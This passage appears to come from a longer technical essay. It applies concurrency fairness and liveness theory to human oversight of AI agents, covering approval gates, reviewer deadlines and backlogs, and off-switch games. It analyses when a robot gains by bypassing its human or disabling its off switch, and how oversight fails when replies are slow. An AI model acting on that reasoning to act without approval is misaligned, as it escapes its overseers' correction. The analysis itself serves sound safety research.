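| Strong fairness | yes | yes | no |

In the usual applications of the theory, the environment sends requests and the system has to respond. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2015), in *CCS*, study a scheduler that must eventually grant every request from its environment, though the environment need not send any. Human approval reverses these roles, since the agent makes the request and the environment has to grant it. A proof that the software responds to everything it receives therefore does not show whether the reviewer will respond to the software.

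The company can count its reviewer as part of the system and still classify her reply as blocking. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (2025) makes a similar choice when it models threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side and take turns in a protected section. A thread may stay in its unprotected section forever, so the paper classifies leaving it as a "blockable" action, even though the thread belongs to the modelled system.

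### The promise behind a non-blocking reply

The company could restore its proof by declaring the reviewer's reply non-blocking. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe this as a promise never to put the system in an environment that can block the action. Here, the company would be promising never to run the agent anywhere that people can fail to answer. The statement "a member of staff reviews the flags" assumes exactly this without saying so.

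The assumption that a human will reply must hold everywhere the agent runs, for as long as the safety case applies. This includes an office during the holidays and the site of a customer who buys the agent but assigns nobody to review its requests. The assumption also covers what could happen, so an office where replies might stop violates it even if the current reviewer has diligently answered every request so far.

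Even if the company can keep this promise, justness may not be enough to produce the review. Suppose answering request 17 involves only the reviewer, because the request sits in a ticketing system until she deals with it. Justness then implies only that she eventually does something, which could be answering request 18 or her email. If answering request 17 also requires the agent to take part, justness guarantees even less, because the agent's other work satisfies it even if the reviewer does nothing.

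Van Glabbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence*, give an example of such a choice. Every morning Alice has either bread with jam or a bacon and egg roll. Weak and strong fairness both imply that she eventually has each of them, even if she is a vegetarian. Under justness, she may choose bread with jam every morning for the rest of her life. Likewise, under justness, a reviewer who chooses each morning between request 17 and another task may always choose the other task.

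A diagram of states and steps may not show whether she has such a choice. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019), van Glabbeek compares two programs. In the first, one component sets a variable *x* to 1 while an independent component increases another variable *y* forever. In the second, a single component chooses in every round between increasing *y* and setting *x* to 1. Both programs have the same diagram, but justness guarantees that *x* becomes 1 in the first program and does not guarantee it in the second.

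The company can make its reviewer more like the first program by removing her choices. If she has no other duties and the ticketing system shows her only the oldest request, her only possible step is to answer it. Given the promise, justness is enough to guarantee an answer. If she also answers email, the company needs a fairness assumption again.

### Whether fairness is warranted by default

Van Glabbeek and Höfner hold that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. They write that assuming fairness essentially means assuming that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and that nothing in our understanding of the physical universe supports this. Repeated attempts can fail even without a refusal like Alice's. Van Glabbeek also describes Bart, who stands at a crowded bar with no queue and never gets his beer because the staff always serve somebody else.

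Van Glabbeek gives a more practical example from wireless networks, where connections between nodes come and go. Engineers want a packet to reach its destination if a chain of working connections leads there and no connection anywhere in the network breaks before the packet arrives. In a model where any connection can appear or disappear at any time, assuming full fairness is enough to prove delivery without either condition. He remarks that this result has little bearing on real networks. The company's equivalent is a model in which any reviewer may come on or go off duty at any time. If replies are non-blocking, assuming full fairness is enough to prove that every request gets an answer, whatever the staffing, which is a good reason to distrust the proof.

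Other researchers rely on fairness and defend it in several ways. Each defence is somewhat convincing for machines and communication channels, but less so for people.

### The alternating bit protocol

The alternating bit protocol is a way to send a series of messages over a channel that sometimes loses them. The sender attaches a 0 or a 1 to each message and repeats the message until the receiver acknowledges that bit. The sender then attaches the other bit to the next message, so the receiver can tell a new message from a repeat.

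If the channel loses every message, no protocol can deliver them, so proving delivery requires assuming that the channel won't fail forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept this fairness assumption as a justified exception. Without it, every such protocol would count as incorrect, and engineers couldn't look for flaws in the protocol's own logic.

The company could use fairness for the same purpose. If its engineers assume that the reviewer answers, they can check whether her approval reaches the right change and whether a second request overwrites the first. Any failure they find is a fault in the software. But their proof holds only if she answers, so the safety case also needs evidence that she will.

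Probability may provide evidence for a fairness assumption about a channel. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's 2015 paper distinguishes an unreliable telephone from a dead one. If every attempt independently succeeds with the same probability *p* > 0, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which tends to zero, and strong fairness seems warranted. If the telephone is dead, *p* is zero and the assumption is false. According to their survey, if each step is its own task, strong fairness proves exactly those liveness properties that hold with probability 1 for every assignment of positive probabilities to the steps, provided that each state has at most countably many steps.

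A reviewer who has left the company corresponds to the dead telephone, and more reminders will not help. One who is merely busy might seem to correspond to the unreliable one. But van Glabbeek objects that a chance of success can stay positive and yet shrink so quickly that success never becomes certain. Suppose the reviewer answers the first reminder with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and the *k*th with probability 1/(*k* + 1)². The probability that she never answers is

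(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

After ten reminders, the chance that she still hasn't answered is 6/11, or about 55%, and further reminders will never bring it below half.

One of van Glabbeek's referees replied that a shrinking chance violates the Markov assumption, which says that what happens next depends only on the present state. If the reviewer's chance of answering falls after each reminder, then each reminder leads to a new state, and the model should include it. This is a fair point, but it counts against the company's four-state drawing, which has a single *request waiting* state and so gives the reviewer the same chance of answering after the hundredth reminder as after the first. A constant chance is plausible for random noise on a channel, but a person who has ignored ninety-nine reminders may well have formed a habit of ignoring them.

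### Fair abstraction

Process algebra is a family of mathematical languages for describing systems and proving that an implementation matches its specification. Many of its proofs use fair abstraction, in which the researcher relabels the steps that don't matter as internal and then ignores any loop of internal steps that has an exit. In the alternating bit protocol, repeated transmission failures form such a loop and successful delivery is the exit. Once the loop is gone, the implementation matches a specification in which messages simply arrive. This amounts to assuming full fairness. Van Glabbeek notes that the default versions of several process algebras include this assumption, so a researcher can rely on it without stating it.

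His counterexample is a buffer that repeatedly reads a 0 or a 1 from its environment and passes it on. If one relabels everything except the handling of 1 as internal, fair abstraction proves that the buffer eventually receives a 1 and passes it on, even though the environment might supply only zeros. The same method applies if 0 stands for the reviewer's rejection of a change, 1 stands for her approval, and the agent continues after a rejection. It then proves that she eventually approves something, however bad the agent's changes are.

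The referee defended fair abstraction here too, arguing that a diagram in which a 1 always remains possible describes a buffer that nobody will put in an environment without 1s. The referee added that anyone who wants to allow for such an environment should add a state for it. Van Glabbeek answered that a model of a system should not depend on where the system will run.

For the company, this disagreement affects only where the premise appears, and it needs the same evidence about people either way. It must show that a state in which nobody will ever answer won't arise before it can leave that state out, following the referee, or call the reply non-blocking, following van Glabbeek.

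### Fairness as a substitute for timing

Lamport instead defends liveness properties as approximations. He concedes that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies one, because answering would take infinitely long and real systems don't run forever. For example, we want a program to finish within a hundred years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing. So we prove that it eventually finishes, which at least shows that it has no infinite loops. Fairness conditions help with such proofs because they let us reason about a program without knowing how fast its parts run.

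Dijkstra attacked fairness in *Position paper on "fairness"* (1987). He called an obligation void if nobody could ever detect a breach of it, and gave the example of a promise to think about someone three times a week. His test case was a program that may print any number of zeros before it prints a one and stops. Fairness would oblige whoever implements the language to make sure the one eventually appears. But the implementer could supply a version that prints zeros forever, and no experiment would prove a breach. Dijkstra concluded that such obligations don't belong in contracts and that fairness "can be ignored with impunity".

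In *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless, since no finite observation can show that a program will never stop. A later note on their paper says the real argument for fairness is that the concept is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

Dijkstra's objection is strongest when applied to the reviewer's contract. A clause that obliges her to answer every request eventually is void in his sense, since she could always say that she hasn't got to it yet. Schneider and Lamport's reply works best for proofs about the software, where "she eventually answers" is a convenient premise. But Lamport's approximation works less well for a reviewer than for a program. Once engineers have ruled out infinite loops, they can calculate or measure how long a program takes on a given machine. A reviewer's instructions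 don't determine how long she takes, so the premise that she answers eventually isn't a simplified version of a known time limit.

Van Glabbeek recommends assuming justness for the whole system and adding fairness only for particular choices where there is a specific reason to expect it. The description of the system then comes with a separate list of fairness formulas. The company's list might contain only the formulas for the human reviewer's answers to individual requests. The safety case would then have to include a reason why each formula is true, based on facts about the reviewer and her employer.

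## What "the overseer will eventually respond" can and cannot prove

Suppose the software company justifies every fairness formula on its list, and so establishes that the reviewer eventually answers every request. It still can't prove that she prevents any particular harm, because her answer may come after the harm.

### Why fairness adds nothing to a safety proof

This is a general result. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, prove that a fairness assumption makes no difference to safety properties as long as it is feasible, meaning that every finite history can still go on to satisfy it. (Their word for feasible is "realizable".) Write *S* for the set of all runs the system can produce, *L* for the set of runs that satisfy the fairness assumption, and *P* for a safety property. If *L* is feasible for *S*, then

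every run in *S* satisfies *P* ⇔ every run in *S* ∩ *L* satisfies *P*.

If every run satisfies *P*, then every fair run does, since fair runs are runs. For the other direction, suppose that some run σ of the system violates *P*. Because *P* is a safety property, σ has a finite opening part σᵢ such that every continuation of σᵢ violates *P*. Because *L* is feasible, the system can continue from σᵢ with some β that makes the whole run σᵢβ fair. This fair run also violates *P*, so if every fair run satisfies *P*, every run does.

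For example, suppose a change containing a faulty clean-up script enters the software on Monday, and the monitor flags it. On Tuesday the script deletes the company's customer records and all the backups. The reviewer opens the flag on Wednesday and reverses the change. This run is fair because she eventually responded to the flag, but reversing the change can't restore the records.

Adding fairness assumptions will not exclude this run. Strong fairness is feasible even for countably many tasks, so the company could assume it for every request the reviewer will ever receive, and the theorem would still apply.

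If the company argues that the script will never delete the records because a person reviews flagged changes, it assumes that the script won't run until she has reviewed this change. That is itself a safety property, so fairness can't establish it either. The company needs something else, such as a gate that holds the change back, or a deadline for her reply that is shorter than the delay before the script runs.

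The theorem does not cover infeasible assumptions, and Baier and Katoen illustrate the problem with a two-state system. In the first state, the system can repeat a step α any number of times or move permanently to the second state, where something bad is true. If we assume that α happens infinitely often, the only possible run stays in the first state forever. We can then "prove" that the bad thing never happens, although the system can reach it in one step.

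The same mistake is easy to make about people. Let α be a review, and let the second state be one in which a harmful change has wrecked the ticketing system and made further reviews impossible. If the safety case assumes that reviews continue forever, that assumption implies that no change ever wrecks the ticketing system. Similarly, response to insistence is infeasible if the reviewer can resign permanently, so assuming it "proves" that she never resigns while a request is waiting. Nobody would accept either proof if it were spelled out, but "human review continues throughout deployment" is easy to accept in a list of assumptions.

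Lamport's definition of machine closure, his name for feasibility, shows that the converse holds as well. He writes C(*R*) for the strongest safety property that *R* implies, and calls *S* and *L* machine closed if

*S* = C(*S* ∩ *L*).

If *L* is feasible, adding it to *S* implies no safety property that *S* did not already have. If *L* is infeasible, the system can produce some finite history that has no continuation in *L*. Assuming *L* then means assuming that this history never occurs, which is a new safety guarantee. So an assumption about the reviewer strengthens the company's safety guarantees exactly when the system can produce a finite history after which the assumption cannot hold.

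### What an eventual response does prove

The company can use its fairness assumption to prove that every harmful change that is flagged is eventually reversed, provided the reviewer recognises the harm and the reversal works. This liveness property rules out a harmful change staying in the software because nobody ever reads its flag.

A guarantee that the overseer will eventually respond is worth more when the harm can be undone. If a change makes the website overcharge customers, the company can reverse it and refund them. Doing so late costs more than doing so early, but it still repairs the damage. If a change publishes customers' home addresses, reversing it takes the page down but doesn't remove the copies other people have made.

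Many harms are reversible only for a while. Suppose a change slowly corrupts the company's data and the company keeps each backup for thirty days. An engineer can restore a clean copy during the first thirty days after the change, but after that every remaining backup contains corrupted data. Calling this harm reversible assumes that the overseer will respond within thirty days, but the fairness assumption implies only that the overseer will respond eventually.

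The guarantee also doesn't imply that the software is ever free of harmful changes. If a new harmful change always goes in before the reviewer removes the previous one, every change is eventually reversed, but the software always contains at least one. The number present at once can even grow without limit.

An approval gate keeps flagged changes out even if the overseer never answers. The company therefore needs the fairness assumption only to show that the good changes among them will eventually be accepted. If the assumption is false, the company loses useful work.

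### What a log can refute

A feasible assumption also can't be refuted from a log, because every log has some continuation that satisfies the assumption. An auditor who finds nine hundred flags unread since the spring has strong reason to doubt that the reviewer will ever read them, but no proof that she won't.

Researchers in runtime verification study which claims a program can check by watching a system while it runs. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) develops a theory of definitive prefixes, which are finite histories that settle whether a claim is true, whatever happens next. At any moment, a claim is definitely true, definitely false or undecided. "The reviewer answers request 17" is undecided until she answers it and definitely true from then on, but it can never become definitely false.

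No finite record can prove or disprove the claim that the overseer answers every request. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Even if she has answered every request so far, she may leave a later one unanswered, and if a request is still waiting, she may answer it later.

A deadline changes this. Bounded response is the assumption that a reply comes within a stated time or number of steps. If F≤*k* *p* means that *p* holds now or within the next *k* units of time, the two claims are

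eventual response: G(request ⇒ F answer)

bounded response: G(request ⇒ F≤*k* answer).

The second is a safety property, so one late reply refutes it.

Amara and colleagues give a rule that shows the difference in the formulas themselves. Since "always *p*" means "never not *p*", eventual response can be rewritten as

¬F(request ∧ ¬F answer).

The first F stands under one negation and the second under two. Their rule guarantees that a program can detect every violation if each operator without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each stands under an even number. This formula has one of each, so the rule guarantees neither. Adding the deadline turns the second F into F≤*k*, which has a time limit, so the rule no longer applies to it. The remaining F stands under one negation, so a program can detect every missed deadline.

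If a company promises a good average response time over the whole future instead of a hard deadline, no log can refute that promise either. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) considers the long-run average response time and finds that finitely many observations can never rule out a claimed upper or lower bound on it. However slow the reviewer has been, enough quick replies later would bring the average down. The company can make the promise testable by promising an average for each calendar month, provided it counts the requests still waiting at the end of the month as well as those the reviewer has answered.

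A missed deadline can be detected only if the clock keeps running. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces the safety-like character of bounded response to the implicit "liveliness" of time. Suppose the company promises a reply within eight working hours, and its ticketing system counts only hours when the office is open. If the office closes permanently after seven of them, the request goes unanswered forever, but the log never shows a missed deadline. A deadline in ordinary hours avoids this problem because those hours pass even when the office is closed.

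Some histories would refute a deadline, so a deadline can also support a safety guarantee. Suppose the clean-up script runs no sooner than 24 hours after the monitor flags the change, and the reviewer checks every flag within eight hours. If she recognises the fault and reverses the change at once, the script never runs. More generally, if the harm takes at least *d* hours and her response takes at most *k* hours, she prevents the harm whenever *k* < *d*. A log with no late replies doesn't show that tomorrow's reply will be on time, but the company can tell from a late reply that its premise has failed.

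### A backlog in which everyone gets an answer

A reviewer can satisfy every fairness assumption so far and still be unable to guarantee a response by any fixed deadline. Suppose requests arrive at a steady 30 an hour, and one reviewer handles 20 an hour without stopping, always taking the oldest first.

Request *n* arrives *n*/30 hours after the start. She finishes it *n*/20 hours after the start, since she has to deal with all the earlier ones first. (This ignores a couple of minutes at the beginning, before the first request comes in.) The wait is therefore

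*n*/20 − *n*/30 = *n*/60 hours,

or one minute for each request in the sequence so far.

| Filed at hour | Request number | Requests then waiting | Answered at hour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 80 | 12 | 4 hours |
| 80 | 2,400 | 800 | 120 | 40 hours |
| 800 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 400 hours |

The overseer answers every request, because each one has only finitely many ahead of it. But a request filed at hour *t* waits *t*/2 hours, so she misses a *k*-hour deadline on every request filed after hour 2*k*. She meets a 24-hour deadline only for requests filed in the first two days, and a one-year deadline only for those filed in the first two years.

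During those two years, no wait in the log would exceed the deadline, though anyone who plotted the waits would see them growing toward it. They grow because the company has hired one person for a job that needs at least one and a half. The reviewer is not at fault, since she works without a break and in the fairest possible order.

If the overseer always took the newest request first, she would never answer some requests. Suppose a request arrives every two minutes, each review takes three, and a request that arrives just as she finishes a review counts as waiting. She reviews requests 1 and 2, and by then requests 3 and 4 have arrived. She takes request 4, then request 5, and by then requests 6 and 7 have arrived, so she takes request 7. She skips request 3 and every third request after it, and she never returns to them because a newer one is always waiting.

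Her record of completed reviews would still look excellent. Each request she answers waits only three or four minutes, whereas one filed at hour 80 would wait 40 hours if she worked oldest first. She completes the same number of reviews either way. A company that measured response times only on completed reviews would therefore prefer the order that leaves a third of its flags unread.

Limiting the queue's length would restore a deadline. If the queue can hold at most 80 requests, including the one the reviewer is working on, and she takes the oldest first, no accepted request waits more than four hours. This holds only while she keeps reviewing 20 requests an hour. The agent would also have to hold back about ten requests an hour, so the limit moves the backlog from the reviewer to the agent.

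### Bounds that exist but that nobody knows

Some assumptions are stronger than "eventually" but weaker than "within 24 hours". In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger argue that ordinary fairness is often weaker than it needs to be. They call a run weakly *k*-bounded if no task stays enabled for more than *k* consecutive positions without happening. The strong version counts only the positions where the task is enabled, even if they aren't consecutive. Finitary fairness is the assumption that every run is bounded for some *k*, which need not be known and may differ from run to run.

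Their example of a run that is fair but not bounded has two steps, *l* and *r*, in the order

*l r l l r l l l r l l l l r* …

Both steps happen infinitely often, but the stretches of *l* keep getting longer. If *r* is a look at the log and *l* is a day of other work, this describes a reviewer who waits one day longer before each look than before the last. The waits in the oldest-first backlog also have no maximum.

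Alur and Henzinger justify the stronger assumption by pointing to how machines work. If a scheduler with *k* possible states passes over a task more than *k* times in a row, it must have been in the same state twice during that stretch, so it could repeat the same loop forever and never run the task. A scheduler that has finitely many states and is always fair must therefore have a bound. A reviewer who follows a fixed weekly rota is similar. But the argument does not extend to the backlog, because her next step depends partly on the queue, which has no maximum length.

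They also prove that finitary weak fairness is equivalent to an assumption about speed. A run satisfies it exactly when one can assign each kind of step a minimum duration above zero and a finite maximum duration that fit the run. They warn that this assumption is inadequate if the speeds of different processors can drift apart without limit, as when a reviewer gets a little slower every month while the agent keeps its pace.

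Probability doesn't provide a bound either. If a random scheduler chooses between two steps with equal probability each time, the resulting run is fair with probability 1 and bounded with probability 0. If the reviewer tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to read the flags, then with probability 1 she will read them infinitely often, but she will also have runs of missed days longer than any fixed limit. So even if a constant chance of reply justifies strong fairness, it does not justify finitary fairness.

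Finitary fairness is useful when several machines have to agree on a value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that under ordinary fairness the machines cannot be sure of agreeing if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that under finitary fairness they can, however many fail. Even an unknown bound helps, because a program can wait longer each time it finds it gave up too early. The waiting time eventually exceeds the bound, so the program gives up too early only finitely often. That would be acceptable for an agent that sends a needless reminder each time it gives up on a reply, but not for one that does something irreversible.

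Finitary fairness still can't prove a safety property about the company's four-state drawing, because it is feasible there. However long the waits have been so far, the longest is finite, and the reviewer could answer promptly from now on. A reply that took three years is consistent with a bound of four years. Alur and Henzinger find that, for programs with finitely many states, replacing ordinary fairness with the finitary version doesn't change which temporal logic properties hold. The company would therefore gain no new liveness guarantee expressible in temporal logic from the drawing either.

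In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound I haven't worked out". Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, makes this stronger reading precise by adding an operator F_p, "promptly". A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is one number *k* such that every run satisfies the formula with F_p replaced by F≤*k*. The number may depend on the system but not on the run.

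A system with three states illustrates the difference. The first and third states are good, the second is bad, and the system can stay in the first for any length of time before it passes through the second and settles in the third forever. Suppose the first state is an office that reads its flags every day, the second is a single chaotic day on which it hands the work to another office, and the third is the new office, which also reads them every day. In every run, there is a point after which nobody misses another day. But the handover may happen in the first year or the fiftieth, so no fixed number of days is enough to reach that point in every run.

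The four assumptions say the same thing about a request and its answer, except for when someone has to fix the number *k*:

| Assumption | How the bound *k* is chosen | Can a finite log refute it? | Does the oldest-first backlog satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual response | separately for each request | no | yes |
| Finitary fairness | once for each run | no | no |
| Prompt response | once for the whole system, but left unstated | no | no |
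| Bounded response | stated in advance | yes | no |

Prompt response is useful for checking software that depends on other people. Kupferman and colleagues give a method for checking whether a combined system that satisfies one prompt formula must also satisfy another. The company could use it to check whether a prompt reviewer is enough to ensure that the agent carries out every decision promptly. If it isn't, the software has a fault, such as an approval that can sit unprocessed for any length of time. The method takes about as much computation as the corresponding check for ordinary temporal logic.

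If the reviewer is prompt, they respond within some fixed deadline in every run, and meeting that deadline is a safety property. But the assumption doesn't specify how long the deadline is. The clean-up script runs after 24 hours, so a three-week deadline would satisfy the assumption without preventing the deletion. The company has to state a deadline under 24 hours and give evidence that the reviewer meets it.

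## Where AI safety arguments assume a response

Researchers have published arguments that depend on a person's reply, much like the fictional software company example. They include formal models of AI agents, theorems about machines that learn from people, and a few safety cases. Most never mention fairness. A simple way to find the hidden premise is to add a run in which nobody replies and check whether the conclusion still holds.

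### Agents that need the user's answer

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a "host agent", a program that takes a request from a user, divides it into sub-tasks and hands these to other agents and tools. Their running example is a financial planner whose user wants a budget and a $1,000 investment. They list 30 properties that such a system should have. Two of them, with A standing for "on every run", are

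AG(request ⇒ AF response)

AG(request ⇒ AF intent resolved).

The first property is that every request eventually gets a final response. The second is that the host agent eventually works out what the user meant. Both are liveness properties, but the second depends more on the user. The software can guarantee the first by itself if "I have given up" counts as a response. It can guarantee the second only for requests that are already clear. When a request is ambiguous, the software has to ask the user, and the property depends on her answer.

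For example, the planner may ask a user with two accounts which one should supply the $1,000, and she may never answer. The formula covers every run, so this run makes it false. The weakest assumption that excludes such runs is that the user eventually answers every question the agent needs answered, and that the questions come to an end. Allegrini and colleagues don't state this assumption. They present the property as a defence against attacks that would trap the agent in "indefinite ambiguity".

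They do state a fairness assumption about other programs, requiring every call to another agent or tool to end eventually. They explain that this keeps the host agent from waiting forever. A failure such as a timeout counts as an ending, so the host agent can easily satisfy the assumption by running a timer and giving up on a program that never answers. But a timer can't help the host agent learn the user's intent, such as which account she meant.

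Their model of a sub-task has states for waiting on another sub-task, for running and for failing, but none for waiting on a person. An engineer who wanted an approval gate could make approval its own sub-task and have the investment depend on it. One of the 30 properties is that a sub-task starts only after everything it depends on is complete, so the planner would never invest without approval. This is a safety property, and it holds even if the user never returns. But another property is that no sub-task waits forever for something it depends on. Once the user has gone, the planner can satisfy both properties only by ending the wait without investing, for instance by cancelling the investment after a day, and the engineer would have to choose that deadline.

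The list also includes the claim that the system can always reach a state in which the host agent replies, written as EF response, where E means "on some run". This formula is true if at least one run from the start contains a reply, even if the system can also reach states from which no reply can follow. The formula for "always possible" would be AG EF response. Even with full fairness, that stronger formula wouldn't guarantee a reply that depends on the user's answer, because the user's answer is a blocking step.

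Allegrini and colleagues leave checking the properties against real code to future work. For now, the properties are requirements, and a developer who adopts the one about intent makes a promise about users.

### Fairness that makes no difference

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) do check their properties with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. A language model writes a protocol for several AI agents that share resources and exchange messages, and the checker searches it for errors. When the checker finds an error, the language model uses the sequence of steps that led to it to repair the protocol. Of 48 tasks, 30 passed at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs.

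The protocols declare each agent a "fair process", which adds weak fairness to the model. But the checker looks only for safety violations, such as two agents holding the same lock, or a deadlock, where no agent can act. Xia and colleagues point out that the fairness assumption therefore does not affect the results and that they keep it by convention. This follows from the theorem on eventual response, since a feasible fairness assumption adds nothing to a safety proof.

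They left out liveness because many sound protocols contain loops that may never end. Their example is that "a reviewer may reject indefinitely". That is a good reason not to require termination, but it doesn't apply to every liveness property. A reviewer who rejects every draft still answers every draft, so

G(submitted ⇒ F answered)

is true of her and false of a reviewer who never replies. The checker could test this property without ruling out endless rejection, and the fairness declaration would then matter. If the reviewer were a person, the declaration would mean that she never stops for good while she has a step to take.

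If a model includes a step in which a reviewer leaves the company, a deadlock check will find any state in which everyone else is stuck waiting for her. Her departure causes the same problem as the fault in six of the 29 repairs, where a coordinating agent finished its work while another agent was still re-sending messages to it, so nobody would ever read the last message. The check won't find the unanswered run of the four-state drawing, because the agent there carries on with other work and the system never deadlocks.

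Passing the check didn't guarantee that the agents would follow the protocol. In the set-up that completed the most work, 8.8% of runs with the stronger of two language models still ended in deadlock or endless activity without progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order. Their runtime monitor doesn't prevent this or enforce fairness.

### A person who answers instantly

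In some models, the human overseer cannot fail to respond. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) represents a person who works with an AI system as an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle machine is a computer that can write a question on a special tape, where the answer instantly replaces it. The person supplies the answers and may also write an emergency-stop symbol that halts the machine.

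Chiodo and colleagues distinguish set-ups by how much a person's answers can change the result. Under "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the machine. With an "endpoint action", the machine hands over to the person for one final decision. In an "involved interaction", the machine may consult the person any number of times. In their route-planning example, the driver might accept or ignore a single route, choose from a list, or answer a series of questions about the trip. They argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person has more chances to notice and correct problems.

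The authors define the machine so that every question gets an instant answer, which is bounded response with a bound of zero. They also write that people don't behave like abstract oracles, and they list fatigue, late notification and too little time to react among the ways human oversight fails.

If the aim is only to compute the right output, an eventual response is enough, because a machine that waits ten days for an answer computes the same result as one that waits a second. To prevent harm, someone must respond by a deadline. In two of the paper's own case studies, people responded too late to prevent the harm. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, the system warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, a guard went to check the attic after the alarm but climbed the wrong staircase, and the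 fire brigade got its first call more than 30 minutes after the alarm.

The model also obscures a choice designers have to make. Under trivial monitoring, the machine might continue unless the person stops it, or pause until she lets it continue. The two designs behave identically if she always answers instantly, but if she is asleep, the first acts without supervision and the second does nothing.

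Involved interaction also requires more replies than the alternatives. If each reply independently arrives with probability 0.99, a process that needs 100 replies has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting them all. The set-up that gives the person the most influence is therefore also the most likely to stall when she is unreliable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine has a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain about *U*. It has three options:

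- It can take the action at once, bypassing her, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it would like to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

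Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is at least zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, suppose the robot thinks a software change has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Making the change at once has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the change if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

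The theorem is about expected values, so it is neither a safety nor a liveness property. People want to conclude from it that the robot never disables its off switch, which is a safety property.

In this game the human always moves after the robot waits. To add silence, let *q* be the probability that she answers, and assume that this doesn't depend on whether the action is good. If she doesn't answer, the robot waits forever and the action never happens, which yields 0, the same as switching the robot off. The existing formula can therefore represent her silence. We set π(*U*) to *q* when *U* is at least zero and to 0 otherwise, which gives

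Δ = *q* E[max{*U*, 0}] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

The robot now gains by waiting only if *q* is large enough. The table gives the threshold for a change worth either 10 or −10:

| Robot's estimate that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she always answers | Waiting is better if she answers with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 33% |
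| 80% | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 95% |

The more confident the robot is, the less it gains from her judgment and the more reliably she has to answer. A robot certain that the change is good does better by bypassing her if there is any chance she won't answer. So she must answer with probability 1 for the theorem to hold whatever the robot believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also observe that if a fixed random process replaces the human's decision, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. The human's decision depends on *U*, which gives the robot a reason to wait. A reviewer's silence usually depends on her holidays and workload, so the robot learns nothing about the change from it.

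The game also doesn't model how long she takes to respond. If delay doesn't reduce the value of a change, it is enough that she eventually answers with probability 1. But suppose the value of a good change falls by 10% for each day of waiting. A robot that is 60% confident then gains by waiting ten days for a reply, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 35%, but not eleven, since 0.9¹¹ is about 31%. Assuming only that she eventually answers allows either delay, so the argument also needs an assumption about how long she takes.

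A deadline would restore the incentive. If the robot acts on its own best estimate when no answer comes in time, waiting is no worse than its alternatives for any value of *q*, apart from the delay itself. But a robot that is 60% confident will then make the change whenever she is silent, with a 40% chance that it is harmful. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, but the switch does not protect anyone in those cases.

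Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their assumption that the human chooses well and spend a section relaxing it. Their example is a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, who should not be able to switch the car off. They also assume that the human will respond, but this assumption is built into their game's order of moves and never stated.

### Later versions of the game

Most later work on the off switch is about how good the human's decision is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the human any kind of irrationality and the robot any belief, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Its authors plan to study repeated interaction next.

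*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may do best by not deferring, even to a rational human, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. In its File Deletion Game, only the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version a piece of code is written for. She always replies ON or OFF, but her reply can't reflect the code's version, which weakens the case for waiting for it.

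*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) models a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. For simplicity, the paper has the robot assume that the human will pause it with a fixed probability *p* > 0 whenever she can, and destroy it with another fixed probability. The two probabilities add up to less than 1, so she may also press neither button.

This is a probabilistic form of strong fairness, like the constant chance of getting through on an unreliable telephone. It sets no deadline, because *p* could be one in a million. It also applies only while the buttons work, and the robot in this model can disable them.

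The robot's measure of human power also depends on what the human can do, not only on what she does. Each enabled button raises the measure by 1, even if she never presses it. But pausing the robot lowers her power, because a paused robot stops helping her, so a high probability that she presses the button may count against enabling it.

### Interruptions that don't stop learning

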